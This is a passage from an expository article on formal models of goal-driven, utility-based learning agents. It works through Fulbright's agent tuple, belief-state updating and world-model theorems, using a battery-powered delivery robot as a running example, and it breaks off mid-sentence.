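# Formal models of goal-driven, utility-based learning agents: sensing, acting, goal change and utility reassessment

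## The model and its parts

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives percepts from an environment and chooses actions that affect it. A formal model describes an agent as a list of sets and functions. The sets contain what the agent can sense, do and store, and the functions define the steps from sensing to acting. Richer models add goals, utilities (numbers that express how good things are for the agent) and functions that change both while the agent runs. *The Expertise Level* (Fulbright, 2022) gives a compact model of this kind and credits it to two textbooks, Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson's *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987) and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

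Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field by Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), reports Carl Hewitt's remark that the question embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. Russell and Norvig (2009) use the term broadly in their textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* (third edition). They say one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that displays "4" after the right keystrokes, but that doing so would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They present the concept as a tool for analysing systems, and it is useful only where choosing an action takes some work.

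### A robot with a battery

One example is a robot that carries parcels along an office corridor with eleven positions, numbered 0 to 10. A charging dock is at position 0, the mail room is at 2, and an office is at 8, behind a door that may be open or shut. The battery holds 20 units of charge. Each move to a neighbouring position uses one unit, and each time step at the dock restores five. The robot's other actions use a negligible amount. If the charge reaches zero away from the dock, the robot stops.

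An environment state is a complete description of the agent's surroundings at one moment. Here, a state consists of the robot's position, the battery charge, the parcel's location (mail room, tray or office) and whether the door is open. The set of all states, *S*, has 11 × 21 × 3 × 2 = 1,386 members. The battery counts as part of the environment even though it is inside the robot's casing, because the agent is only the part of the robot that makes decisions, and that part has to find out the charge just as it does the other facts.

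The robot's sensors provide much less than the full state. The robot can read its exact position, and a weight sensor in the tray detects whether the parcel is there. The camera shows the door only from position 8. The battery gauge has four bands: 0–4, 5–9, 10–14 and 15–20. A percept is the combination of all sensor readings at one moment. Only 96 percepts are possible, so many states produce the same percept. For example, when the robot is at position 3 with an empty tray and the gauge in its top band, it could be in any of 24 states.

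The robot has six actions: move left, move right, pick up, put down, charge and wait. As it acts, it produces a run, which is a sequence of alternating states and actions. A goal is a condition that the agent tries to bring about or maintain. The robot has two goals, to get the parcel into the office and to recharge its battery. A utility function assigns a number to each state, or in some versions to each whole run, to measure how good that state or run is for the agent.

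### From reflexes to learning

The simplest description of an agent is a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. In principle, a designer could write this function out as a table, but the table would be too large to be practical. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the first edition of *Intelligent Agents*, calculated that a program that can only play chess would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries. A real agent has to produce its behaviour from something much smaller, and the standard agent types differ in what they store to do this.

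The last chapter of Genesereth and Nilsson's 1987 book, *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, starts with tropistic agents, which store nothing, and goes on to hysteretic agents and knowledge-level agents, according to the table of contents on ProofWiki. Most of the field was then working on isolated components such as theorem provers and vision systems, and Russell and Norvig call the book's treatment of whole agents an "influential exception".

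Prokopenko, Kowalczyk and colleagues, in *Designing and Modelling Situated Agents Systematically*, restate the tropistic agent as a tuple, that is, an ordered list of parts: ⟨*W*, *P*, *E*, sense, do, behaviour⟩. *W* is the set of external states and *E* the set of effectors, or actions. *P* divides *W* into subsets that do not overlap, and the agent can tell two states apart only if they fall into different subsets. Three functions connect these sets:

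- sense: *W* → *P* takes the true state and returns the subset it belongs to.
- behaviour: *P* → *E* takes that subset and returns an action.
- do: *E* × *W* → *W* takes the action and the true state and returns the next state.

A tropistic design for the delivery robot is a table with 96 rows, one for each percept. This is a problem at position 3 with an empty tray, where the robot may be on its way to fetch the parcel or may have already delivered it. The percept is the same in both cases, so the action must be the same too. Russell and Norvig give the example of a vacuum cleaner that serves two squares and has a dirt sensor but no location sensor. If its rule for a clean square is "move left" and it starts in the left-hand square, it will try to move left forever.

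A hysteretic agent avoids this problem by keeping an internal state. An update function combines the old internal state with the new percept to give the next internal state, and the agent's behaviour then depends on both internal state and percept. Prokopenko and colleagues built such agents for a league of simulated robot football. Under one of their tropistic rules, the player kicks the ball if it is near. A hysteretic rule can be more sophisticated. If the player has enough stamina, remembers where the opponents' goal is, and sees the ball close by on nearly the opposite side, it nudges the ball round with a weak kick and then shoots. To get past position 3, the delivery robot needs only a single stored bit that records whether it has delivered the parcel.

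A knowledge-level agent's internal state is a database of sentences, which represent the agent's beliefs and may be wrong or out of date. *Multiagent Systems*, by Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl, defines the functions for a similar agent, whose database holds formulae of first-order logic. One function takes the database and a percept and returns a revised database. Another takes the database and returns an action, which the agent finds by proving things from the formulae in it. A robot built this way could store "the parcel is in the tray" and "each move uses one unit" and derive what follows from the two together, which it couldn't do with a stored bit.

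Russell and Norvig's first two agent types resemble these. Their simple reflex agent acts on the current percept alone, like a tropistic agent. Their model-based reflex agent keeps an internal state. To update that state, they say, the agent needs to know how the world changes by itself and what its own actions do. Both kinds still choose actions by fixed rules.

The goal-based agent replaces the rules with a description of desirable situations and uses its model to look for actions that lead to one. Russell and Norvig argue that the extra work makes the agent more flexible, since a designer can send a goal-based taxi somewhere new by changing its goal, whereas each of a reflex taxi's turning rules works for only one destination. But goals only sort outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, so the agent has no way to choose when two goals conflict or when it can't be certain of reaching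 any of them. A utility-based agent can make these trade-offs because it assigns a number to each outcome. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The delivery robot will need something like this as soon as the parcel and the battery require it to go in opposite directions.

Any of these designs can become a learning agent. In the third edition, Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into four components. The performance element picks actions, and in the earlier designs it was the whole agent. A critic judges how well the agent is doing, a learning element uses that feedback to modify the performance element, and a problem generator proposes experiments. In their example, a taxi swerves across three lanes, the critic observes other drivers swearing, and the learning element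 adds a rule against the manoeuvre. The critic judges by a performance standard that Russell and Norvig insist must stay fixed. They write that one should think of the standard as outside the agent altogether, because the agent must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour.

### Fulbright's tuple

Fulbright puts nearly all of this into one list of fourteen items, {*K*, *M*, *U*, *G*, *S*, *T*, *A*, see, do, action, model, learn, alter, assess}. In the table, × joins a function's inputs and the arrow points to its output.

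| Part | Definition | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| *K* | Set of general knowledge statements | What the agent knows about how things work |
| *M* | Set of internal states or models | The agent's own descriptions of objects and situations, including the one it is in |
| *U* | Set of utility values | How much weight the agent gives to things at present |
| *G* | Set of goals | What the agent is trying to achieve |
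| *S* | Set of environment states | Every way the surroundings could be |
| *T* | Partitions of *S* that the agent can distinguish | The possible percepts, each a group of states that look alike |
| *A* | Set of actions | Everything the agent can do |
| see | *S* → *T* | Turns the true state into a percept |
| do | *A* × *S* → *S* | Turns an action and the true state into the next state |
| action | *M* × *G* × *K* × *U* × *T* → *A* | Chooses what to do |
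| model | *M* × *G* × *K* × *U* × *T* → *M* | Updates the picture of the situation |
| learn | *M* × *G* × *K* × *U* × *T* → *K* | Updates general knowledge |
| alter | *M* × *G* × *K* × *U* × *T* → *G* | Changes the goals |
| assess | *M* × *G* × *K* × *U* × *T* → *U* | Changes the utility values |

Several parts of the model come from earlier agent models. *S*, *T*, *A*, see and do are the tropistic agent's states, subsets, effectors, sense and do, with some changes in notation. *M* serves the same purpose as the hysteretic agent's internal state, and *K* resembles the knowledge-level agent's database. *G* and *U* are the parts that distinguish Russell and Norvig's goal-based and utility-based agents. The last five functions all take the same five inputs, so anything the agent stores may influence anything it decides or revises. Two of the fourteen items, the true states and the function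 that changes them, are odd to include in a description of an agent because they belong to the world outside it. Prokopenko and colleagues objected to the tropistic tuple for the same reason and moved both into a separate environment simulator.

The alter and assess functions distinguish the model from Russell and Norvig's, which has no separate functions for changing goals and utilities. Their learning element can modify any component of the agent, using feedback from the critic. Fulbright makes each change a regular step in the agent's cycle. He justifies assess by urgency, meaning that the cost or benefit of reaching a goal depends on when the agent acts on it. His only example is an agent with the goal "recharge batteries". Recharging may be worth little to the agent when it sets out, but its value rises as the charge falls, until it outranks every other goal.

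The paper gives that example only one sentence because Fulbright's main aim is to define expertise in a way that applies to both people and machines. He includes the tuple in his review of earlier literature because an expert is certainly an intelligent agent. His own Model of Expertise lists twelve skills and fourteen stores of knowledge. Alter is one of the skills, but assess is not listed separately, because Fulbright treats adjusting utility values as part of a broader skill, evaluate. He then compares well-known programs with the list and finds their goals narrow. He writes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, "would never synthesize a goal of 'acquire a ham sandwich.'" *Synthetic Expertise* (2022) also describes goals and utility values as driving an expert's perceiving, reasoning and acting over time.

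Fulbright deliberately leaves implementation open, so the tuple belongs with what Wooldridge and Jennings call agent theories, which are essentially specifications, rather than with architectures, which are the step from a specification towards a working system. Fulbright also reports no experiment, and no result shows that an agent built to this plan would do better than one built to another. The tuple is useful as a list of the jobs that a goal-driven, utility-based, learning agent has to do, and one can then ask how an agent could do each one.

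### One cycle

To apply the model to the robot, one has to decide the order in which the functions operate. Fulbright writes only that agents repeatedly execute a "perceive-reason-act-learn cycle", which leaves open where the model, alter and assess functions come in. Simpler models are more explicit. The skeleton program in Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter updates its memory with the percept, chooses an action, and then records the action in memory. In the control loop in the lecture slides *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013), the agent observes, updates its internal state, selects and performs an action, and then observes again. The order is easy to get right when there is only one store to update, but Fulbright's agent has four, and each is used in updating the others.

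From here on, the functions run in the order *see*, *model*, *learn*, *alter*, *assess*, *action*, *do*. *Model* comes directly after *see* because the remaining functions all depend on the agent's situation. *Learn* comes next because a new percept shows how the previous action turned out, so learning still happens after acting, as in Fulbright's phrase. *Alter* precedes *assess* so that a newly added goal has a utility value before the agent chooses what to do. It is unclear from the signatures whether *G*, for example, stands for one goal or the whole collection; here each function receives whatever the stores hold at that moment.

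Someone switches the robot on in the mail room and loads the parcel. The gauge is in the 10–14 band. Delivering the parcel and then returning to the dock takes 6 + 8 = 14 moves, which a charge of 14 would just cover. *U* assigns delivery a value of 10 and recharging a value of 2 (the numbers are invented, since Fulbright gives no rule for computing them), so the robot sets off. Two moves later, it is at position 4 with a true charge of 9, and the office door is shut.

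See receives this state and returns a percept: position 4, gauge at 5–9, tray loaded. The percept contains nothing about the door.

Model receives the percept and the contents of the four stores. At position 3 the gauge still read 10–14, and the charge recorded in *M* was between 10 and 13. According to *K*, a move uses one unit, so the charge should now be between 9 and 12, but the gauge reads 5–9. Only 9 fits both ranges, so model returns a description in which the charge is exactly 9, a value no sensor on the robot could have supplied. It also classifies the situation, the role Fulbright stresses; his example is a "danger" model that lets an agent recognise a hazard. The robot is in a hazardous situation because going on to the office and then back to the dock would take 4 + 8 = 12 units, more than the 9 it has.

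Learn receives the same kinds of input, with the new description now in *M*, and returns *K* with the added statement that a reading of 10–14 in the mail room does not guarantee enough charge for a delivery and the trip back. This statement will still be true tomorrow, when the details in *M* are out of date.

Alter returns the two goals unchanged, since nothing has made either pointless. If the robot had been outside the shut office door, alter might have replaced "parcel in the office" with "parcel back in the mail room". Assess leaves delivery at 10 and raises recharging from 2 to 12. Action takes the revised stores and the percept and returns "move left", towards the dock. Do takes that action and the true state and returns the next state, in which the robot is at position 3, the charge is 8, the parcel is still in the tray and the door is still shut.

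Three more moves bring the robot to the dock with 5 units left. It charges fully in three time steps and reaches the office eight moves later with 12 units, more than enough to get back. The parcel arrives fifteen time steps after the robot turned round. If the robot had gone straight on, the parcel would have arrived in four time steps, but the robot would have been stuck at the far end of the corridor, eight moves from the dock with 5 units left.

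The signatures also permit all five functions to run at once, each using what the previous cycle left in the stores, and this would have changed the run. Assess still raises the value of recharging to 12, but action uses the old values, 10 for delivery and 2 for recharging, and returns "move right". The robot turns back one cycle late, from position 5, so it makes two extra moves and reaches the dock with 3 units of charge instead of 5. If it had had only 4 units left at position 4, the same delay would have left it five moves from the dock with 3 units.

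## Sensing and internal models

### Percepts as a partition

Fulbright's *see* function partitions the delivery robot's set of 1,386 states, *S*, into 96 cells, one for each percept. The cells range in size from 5 to 24 states, so the robot's sensors never identify a state completely.

A tropistic agent has to treat all the states in a cell alike. This does no harm if one action is best throughout the cell. For example, when the robot is at position 4 with the parcel in its tray and the office door open, going on to the office and then back to the dock takes 12 units of charge. If the gauge reads 15–20, the robot has enough charge for the trip. If the gauge reads 10–14, the charge may or may not be enough.

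Suppose the charge is equally likely to be 10 or 14 units. A delivery followed by a safe return is worth 10, a late delivery after going back to charge is worth 6, and a delivery that leaves the robot stranded is worth 0 (these values are invented). With 14 units the robot should go right to deliver, and with 10 it should go left to charge first. If it could tell the two states apart, it would average (10 + 6) / 2 = 8. Because both states produce the same percept, it averages only (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 by always going right or 6 by always going left, a loss of at least 2.

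Choosing at random doesn't help here, because any mixture of the two actions gives an average between 5 and 6. It can help in other environments, such as one that Cifuentes (2026) describes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The environment has three states, and the agent has to reach the third. The first two look the same, but the agent needs to take a different action in each to get there. A memoryless agent that always responds to the same observation in the same way never arrives, like the vacuum cleaner that keeps trying to move left. If it picks its actions at random, it arrives with probability 1, though it may take a while.

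### Noisy sensors

According to the textbook section *Agents and Environments*, sensors can be noisy, unreliable or broken, and even reliable readings can leave the state of the world ambiguous. A partition represents only this ambiguity, because it assumes that a given state always produces the same percept.

To represent noise as well, *see* has to assign each state a probability for every percept. Cifuentes gives the example of a sensor that sometimes reports the true state and sometimes reports only that it has failed. A partition is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. Sutton and Barto's lecture slides *Partial Observability* let the probabilities depend on the agent's last action too, which covers a robot that sees more after turning its camera.

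If the gauge is noisy and sometimes shows the wrong band, the robot can't conclude, as it did on its first trip, that its charge was exactly 9. The charge could also be 10, 11 or 12, so the robot has to work out how likely each value is.

### Internal state and belief states

The *Intelligent Agents* slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne give the hysteretic agent's update function as *next*: *I* × *Per* → *I*, where *I* is the set of internal states and *Per* is the set of percepts. In this version, the agent's action depends only on the updated internal state.

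This definition doesn't specify what the internal state should contain. *Agents and Environments* lists several possibilities, from a counter that marks the agent's place in a list of instructions to a record of where a delivery robot left a parcel when it went to find a key. Its main example is a household agent that stocks up on toilet paper when the price is well below the average of the last 20 days. The agent could store all 20 prices, or it could store a single number and move it one-twentieth of the way towards each new price. This number only approximates the average, because recent prices count for more, but it is much easier to maintain.

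The standard internal state for an agent acting under uncertainty is a belief state, a probability distribution over environment states given everything the agent has perceived and done so far. (*Agents and Environments* uses the term more loosely, for anything the agent remembers.) Belief states belong to the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied this theory, which came from operations research, to how AI agents choose actions.

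A POMDP contains states, actions, rewards and two sets of probabilities. P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) is the probability of percept *o* when the agent has done *a* and arrived in *s*′. If *b*(*s*) is the agent's current probability for state *s*, Bayes' rule gives the new probability for each state *s*′:

*b*′(*s*′) = P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ<sub>*s*</sub> P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) ÷ P(*o* | *b*, *a*)

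The sum is the probability of *s*′ before the agent reads its sensors. The agent multiplies this by the probability that *s*′ would produce the percept it received, then divides by the overall probability of that percept so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The robot is again at position 3, with charges of 10, 11, 12 and 13 equally likely. Its gauge now shows the correct band 80% of the time. When the true band is one of the two in the middle, the gauge shows each neighbouring band 10% of the time. The robot moves right, which uses one unit of charge, and the gauge reads 5–9.

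| Charge after the move | Probability before the reading | Probability of a 5–9 reading | Product | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.727 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.091 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.091 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.091 |

The products add up to 0.275, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The robot is now 73% sure that it has 9 units, instead of certain as it was with a perfect gauge. There is a 9% chance that it has 12, just enough to deliver the parcel and return. With the values used earlier, going on would be worth only about 0.9, so the robot should still turn back.

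If the robot waits a moment and the gauge reads 5–9 again, the probability of 9 units rises to 96%. If the gauge reads 10–14 instead, the two readings cancel out and all four charges are equally likely again. Both results assume that the gauge's errors are independent. If the gauge is stuck, a second reading adds no information. To allow for that, the designer would have to include "gauge stuck" in the state so that the robot could assign it a probability.

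If its probabilities are right, an agent with a belief state can forget its past percepts and actions, because they contain nothing more that would help it choose what to do. But belief states are large. The robot's is a list of 1,386 probabilities, and a complete plan has to give an action for every such list that could arise. In a 1996 technical report, also called *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling and colleagues showed that one can sometimes extract a controller with a finite memory, closer to the robot with one stored bit, from the solution to a POMDP.

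An agent may not need anything as elaborate as a belief state, but it needs some memory. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that sees the full state but doesn't know which of several domains it is in. The domains differ in how actions change the state. For example, the delivery robot might have a new battery in one domain and a worn battery that uses two units per move in another. With 14 units at position 4, the robot should go on if the battery is new and turn back if it is worn.

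Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both domains must have different memory contents in each when it reaches such a state, whatever method it uses to update its memory. If the agent's permitted loss in both domains is the same fraction η of the loss from a wrong choice at that state, after allowing for discounting and the chance of getting there, the two distributions of memory contents differ by at least 1 − 2η, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With η = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8, so someone who saw only the agent's memory and thought the two domains equally likely could name the right one at least 90% of the time. The result doesn't apply if some single action is good enough in both domains.

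### Sensing that costs something

Many sensors use time or power, so an agent also has to decide when to use them. Suppose the robot can run a test that measures its exact charge. When the charge was either 10 or 14, knowing which would have raised the expected value from 6 to 8, so the test would have been worth up to 2. After the unreliable reading of 5–9, the robot would change its plan only if the test showed a charge of 12, which has a probability of 1/11. It would then gain 10 − 6 = 4, so the test is worth 4/11, or about 0.36. If a reliable gauge reads 15–20, the test is worth nothing, because no result could change what the robot does.

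This calculation needs probabilities that an agent may not have. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, studied agents that need not know how their environment behaves, and that may change their goals when something unexpected happens. Such an agent follows a plan and checks whether the world matches its expectations. Earlier research on these agents had treated checking as free. Dannenhauer and colleagues gave each sensing action a cost, and they defined four kinds of expectation that an agent could check:

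- Individual action expectations cover the conditions an action requires and the effects it should have. After moving right, the robot checks that its position has changed.
- Informed expectations cover the combined effects of all the actions so far. The robot also checks that the parcel it picked up earlier is still in the tray.
- Goal-regressed expectations cover whatever the rest of the plan depends on, which the agent finds by working backwards from the goal. The robot checks that it still has the parcel and enough charge, and that the door is open.
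- State-based expectations cover the whole predicted state, which the agent compares with what it perceives.

Suppose using the weight sensor consumes resources and the parcel falls out at position 5. A robot that checks only the effects of each move uses few resources on sensing, but it continues to the office with an empty tray. A robot that compares whole states detects the loss immediately, but it also uses resources to check facts irrelevant to the delivery.

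Dannenhauer and colleagues also varied how often the agent checks and compared their new methods with earlier ones in experiments. They proved that minimizing sensing costs is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. No one knows a fast method for all such problems, so agents will usually need rules of thumb.

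Expectations can also be too precise. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe a system that Wilson and others developed for an underwater vehicle. It predicts upper and lower bounds for quantities such as speed, so small variations don't make the vehicle reconsider its goals needlessly.

### Updating the situation and updating knowledge

The Bayesian update is one way to carry out Fulbright's *model* function, which describes the present situation. It takes the probabilities of transitions and percepts as given. Those probabilities belong in *K*, the agent's general knowledge, so they are changed by *learn*. Zhu (2026) makes a similar distinction in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. An agent that knows how the environment works but can't see its full state needs filtering, or state estimation, while one that doesn't know how the environment works needs system identification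 or reinforcement learning.

The distinction depends partly on what the designer counts as the state. The charge each move uses is a fact about how the world works, but a designer could also include it in the state as a hidden variable that never changes. The agent would then learn its value through the Bayesian update. Zhu similarly points out that an agent that can see the whole physical state of an unfamiliar environment still benefits from its history, because past transitions help it work out how the environment behaves. In practice, the main difference between *M* and *K* is how long their contents stay true.

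In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. A model-based learner also estimates how the world works and plans with that estimate. Suppose the robot's knowledge includes the statement that each move uses one unit. When it leaves the dock with 20 units, it expects the gauge to drop to 10–14 after six moves. But the battery is worn and the gauge drops after four, so each move has used about 1.5 units. The robot can correct its estimate with the same rule as the toilet-paper agent, moving it one-twentieth of the way towards each new figure. The estimate is 1.025 after one trip like this and about 1.2 after ten. At that rate, the 14 moves from the mail room to the office and back to the dock use about 17 units instead of 14. Small corrections prevent one odd reading from distorting *K*, but they also make the robot slow to recognise a real change.

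A model-free learner doesn't estimate how the world works. One common kind stores a Q-function, which is an estimate of how good each action is in each state, and corrects it after every step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward for the step, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the robot's estimate for moving right at position 4 with 10 units is 7. It makes the move, receives no reward, and finds that the best action at position 5 has an estimated value of only 3. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the estimate falls from 7 to 6.6. Over many trips, these corrections lower the estimates for earlier moves that lead to getting stranded, and the robot learns to turn round at position 4. It never stores a figure for how much charge a move uses. If it must use percepts instead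 of states, it can at best learn an average value for each cell, and it still can't tell 10 units from 14.

Current systems don't always keep these parts separate. Zhu notes that people now use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. A policy predicts the next action, a forward model predicts an action's result, and an inverse model infers which action produced a given change. All three are conditional distributions of a single joint distribution over actions and observations, so one network can learn them all. Zhu's notation still has counterparts of *M* and *K*, namely a compact representation that the system computes from its recent history and the parameters that training adjusts. When learning changes how an agent represents the world, it may also remove concepts that the agent's utilities refer to.

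### World models in competent agents

*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives model-free reinforcement learning, which includes Q-learning, as a prime example of adaptive behaviour without an explicit internal model. Such an agent may still have learned how the world works in a less obvious form. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that it must have done so if it is competent at a wide enough range of goals.

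Their theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent. The transition probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal is something to achieve now, at the next step or eventually. The agent's choices are deterministic, and for every goal its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate every transition probability *P* with an error of at most

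√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. For instance, suppose the office door is open on 70% of the robot's visits. Someone asks the robot to visit the door 20 times and either find it open at most *r* times or find it open more than *r* times. The robot's first action shows which outcome it is pursuing. When *r* is low, a competent robot aims for more than *r*. As *r* rises, the robot switches to "at most *r*" at the median number of openings, which is 14. An observer can infer from the switch that the probability of finding the door open is about 14/20. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact.

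With *P* = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Even if the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), the error is at most about 0.2 at depth 101. For rare transitions, though, the error can be large relative to the true probability, so the agent may not have learned them. The result also depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that, if an agent is optimal only at goals it must achieve with its first action, one can infer nothing definite about the transition probabilities from its choices.

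Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, training agents on different amounts of data from random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for any of them. The researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents became able to handle goals of greater depth *n*. This suggests that the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary, although a 20-state environment is a very small test.

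The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan. The theorem could therefore apply to a Q-learner. In Fulbright's terms, the contents of *K* could be spread through the function that chooses actions, with no separate store.

The wide range of goals matters because the optimal policy for a single task gives only partial information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that finding out which policy is optimal for one task in an environment with *n* states and *m* actions provides *n* log *m* bits of information about that environment, assuming that almost every possible environment has exactly one optimal policy. For an environment with 1,386 states and six actions, like the robot's, that is about 3,600 bits. Specifying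 the environment exactly would take infinitely many bits, since transition probabilities are real numbers.

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't see the whole state. Cifuentes extended the theorem to such environments, and to agents that choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. Strangely, the result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. There is also no time limit, so after the first action the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random. It needs to know about the world only to choose that first action. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also thinks that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

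Both versions of the theorem are hard to apply to the delivery robot. Once it runs out of charge away from the dock, it can't reach any other position, which violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other. An agent that can do itself lasting damage also can't safely move at random until it succeeds.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is equally competent at everything. They prove that a suboptimal agent that considers only the current state can't keep to any fixed failure rate below 1 on goals of every depth. This doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who set a maximum depth and let the agent use its history. Richens and colleagues had also pointed out that their proof needs competence at only *n* particular goals. But the objection is a good reason to ask which parts of the world an agent has modelled accurately.

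Lu and colleagues do this by testing one transition at a time, with goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. With *P* = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, their limit on the error is about 0.03, compared with 0.07 in the original theorem by Richens and colleagues. The advantage disappears for very deep goals, because part of Lu and colleagues' limit depends on δ and not on depth. At depth 1,001, their limit is 0.027, compared with 0.022 in the original theorem. Their main algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge of a familiar environment but can't use the agent to learn about an unfamiliar one.

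### Distinctions that depend on the goal

In Fulbright's model, *see* divides the states the same way whatever the agent's goal. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose instead that an agent's goal determines which situations it treats as different. They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that are equally good for the goal belong to the same "telic state". In their example, a person who only wants to reach the park can treat every route as equivalent. If the person also wants coffee, the routes fall into two groups, depending on whether they pass a favourite café.

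A similar idea applies to the robot, although telic states group whole courses of experience and *see* groups states at one moment. At position 4 with the parcel, a robot whose only goal is delivery needs to determine whether it has at least 4 units of charge. If it must also return to the dock, the threshold is 12, or 11 at position 5. None of these thresholds matches the edge of a band on the gauge. A more useful quantity is the margin, the charge minus the amount the rest of the trip requires. No sensor measures the margin, but *model* can estimate it from the percept and the agent's goals and knowledge. Fulbright's model therefore lets goals affect the distinctions in *M* but not those in *T*.

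Amir and colleagues support their proposal with philosophical argument and a review of earlier research. They assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment and do not address how it acquires one. Keeping only the distinctions that the current goal requires is also risky. If the robot stored only its margin for the office trip, that number would be useless when someone asked it to deliver to position 10. An agent with many possible goals needs to preserve more distinctions. Yamin and colleagues treat two domains as interchangeable only if the same actions are good in both for every goal in question, so adding a goal can require the agent to distinguish domains that it could previously treat as one.

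Lange and Kording's account of human thinking suggests how an agent could do both. They argue that people have a vast store of knowledge about objects and how they behave, and build new causal models on the spot to suit the situation and their goals. A similar agent would keep broad, slowly changing knowledge in *K* and use it to build a small model in *M* for its current goal.

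## Goals and utilities as functions

Fulbright's tuple contains a set of goals, *G*, and a set of utility values, *U*, but he doesn't specify what either applies to. They could apply to single states, whole runs or the agent's observations, and the choice affects what a designer can ask the agent to do.

### Good states, bad states and tests on runs

Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne define two common kinds of goal in their slides *Intelligent Agents*. An achievement goal is a set of good states, and the agent succeeds if it brings about at least one of them. A maintenance goal is a set of bad states, and the agent succeeds if it avoids them all. For the delivery robot, "parcel in the office" is an achievement goal that 462 of the 1,386 states satisfy. "Never run flat away from the dock" is a maintenance goal with 60 bad states. Recharging is also an achievement goal, but the robot recharges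 mainly to meet the maintenance goal.

Both kinds are special cases of a yes-or-no test on runs, a function that returns 1 if the agent succeeds on a run and 0 if it fails. A test can also depend on order or timing, as in "deliver the parcel within 15 steps without running flat on the way". If actions have uncertain results, the same agent may pass on some runs and fail on others. The slides give a strict standard, under which the agent must pass on every possible run, and a lenient one, under which a single successful run is enough. The robot fails the strict standard if there is any chance that the office door stays shut, while even a robot that moves at random can meet the lenient one. A more useful measure is the probability of success, the total probability of all the runs that pass.

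### Utilities over states and over runs

An agent passes through many states during a run, so if utilities are assigned to individual states, the designer also has to decide how to combine them into a value for the run. The slides suggest taking the minimum, maximum, sum or average.

Taking the maximum, minimum or sum of state utilities over a run can give very different results. Suppose a state is worth 1 if the parcel is in the office and 0 otherwise. The maximum is then 1 exactly when the robot has delivered the parcel, so it reproduces the achievement goal. If running flat away from the dock is worth 0 and every other state is worth 1, the minimum reproduces the maintenance goal. Summing the first utility over the run rewards early delivery. On the robot's first trip, over 30 time steps, charging first would earn 16 and going straight to the office would earn 27. The sum favours going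 straight there, so the designer would have to add a penalty for getting stuck. Reinforcement learning usually uses a sum in which later states count for less.

Some utilities depend on the whole run. Tileworld is a simulated grid in which an agent pushes tiles into holes. Holes appear at random and may disappear before the agent reaches them. The utility of a run *r* is

*u*(*r*) = holes filled in *r* ÷ holes that appeared in *r*

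A single state can't contain this information. Suppose two runs end in the same state, with no holes on the grid. In one run, ten holes appeared and the agent filled them all, so the utility is 1. In the other, the agent filled two of ten holes and the other eight disappeared, so the utility is 0.2.

Adding a fixed number of points for each filled hole doesn't work either. Filling a new hole raises an agent's utility from 1/2 to 2/3 if it had filled one hole out of two, but only from 1/2 to 6/11 if it had filled five out of ten. To make the ratio a function of the state, the designer would have to add counters to the state for holes filled and holes that have appeared.

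With a utility over runs, one can compare whole agents. The expected utility of an agent in an environment is

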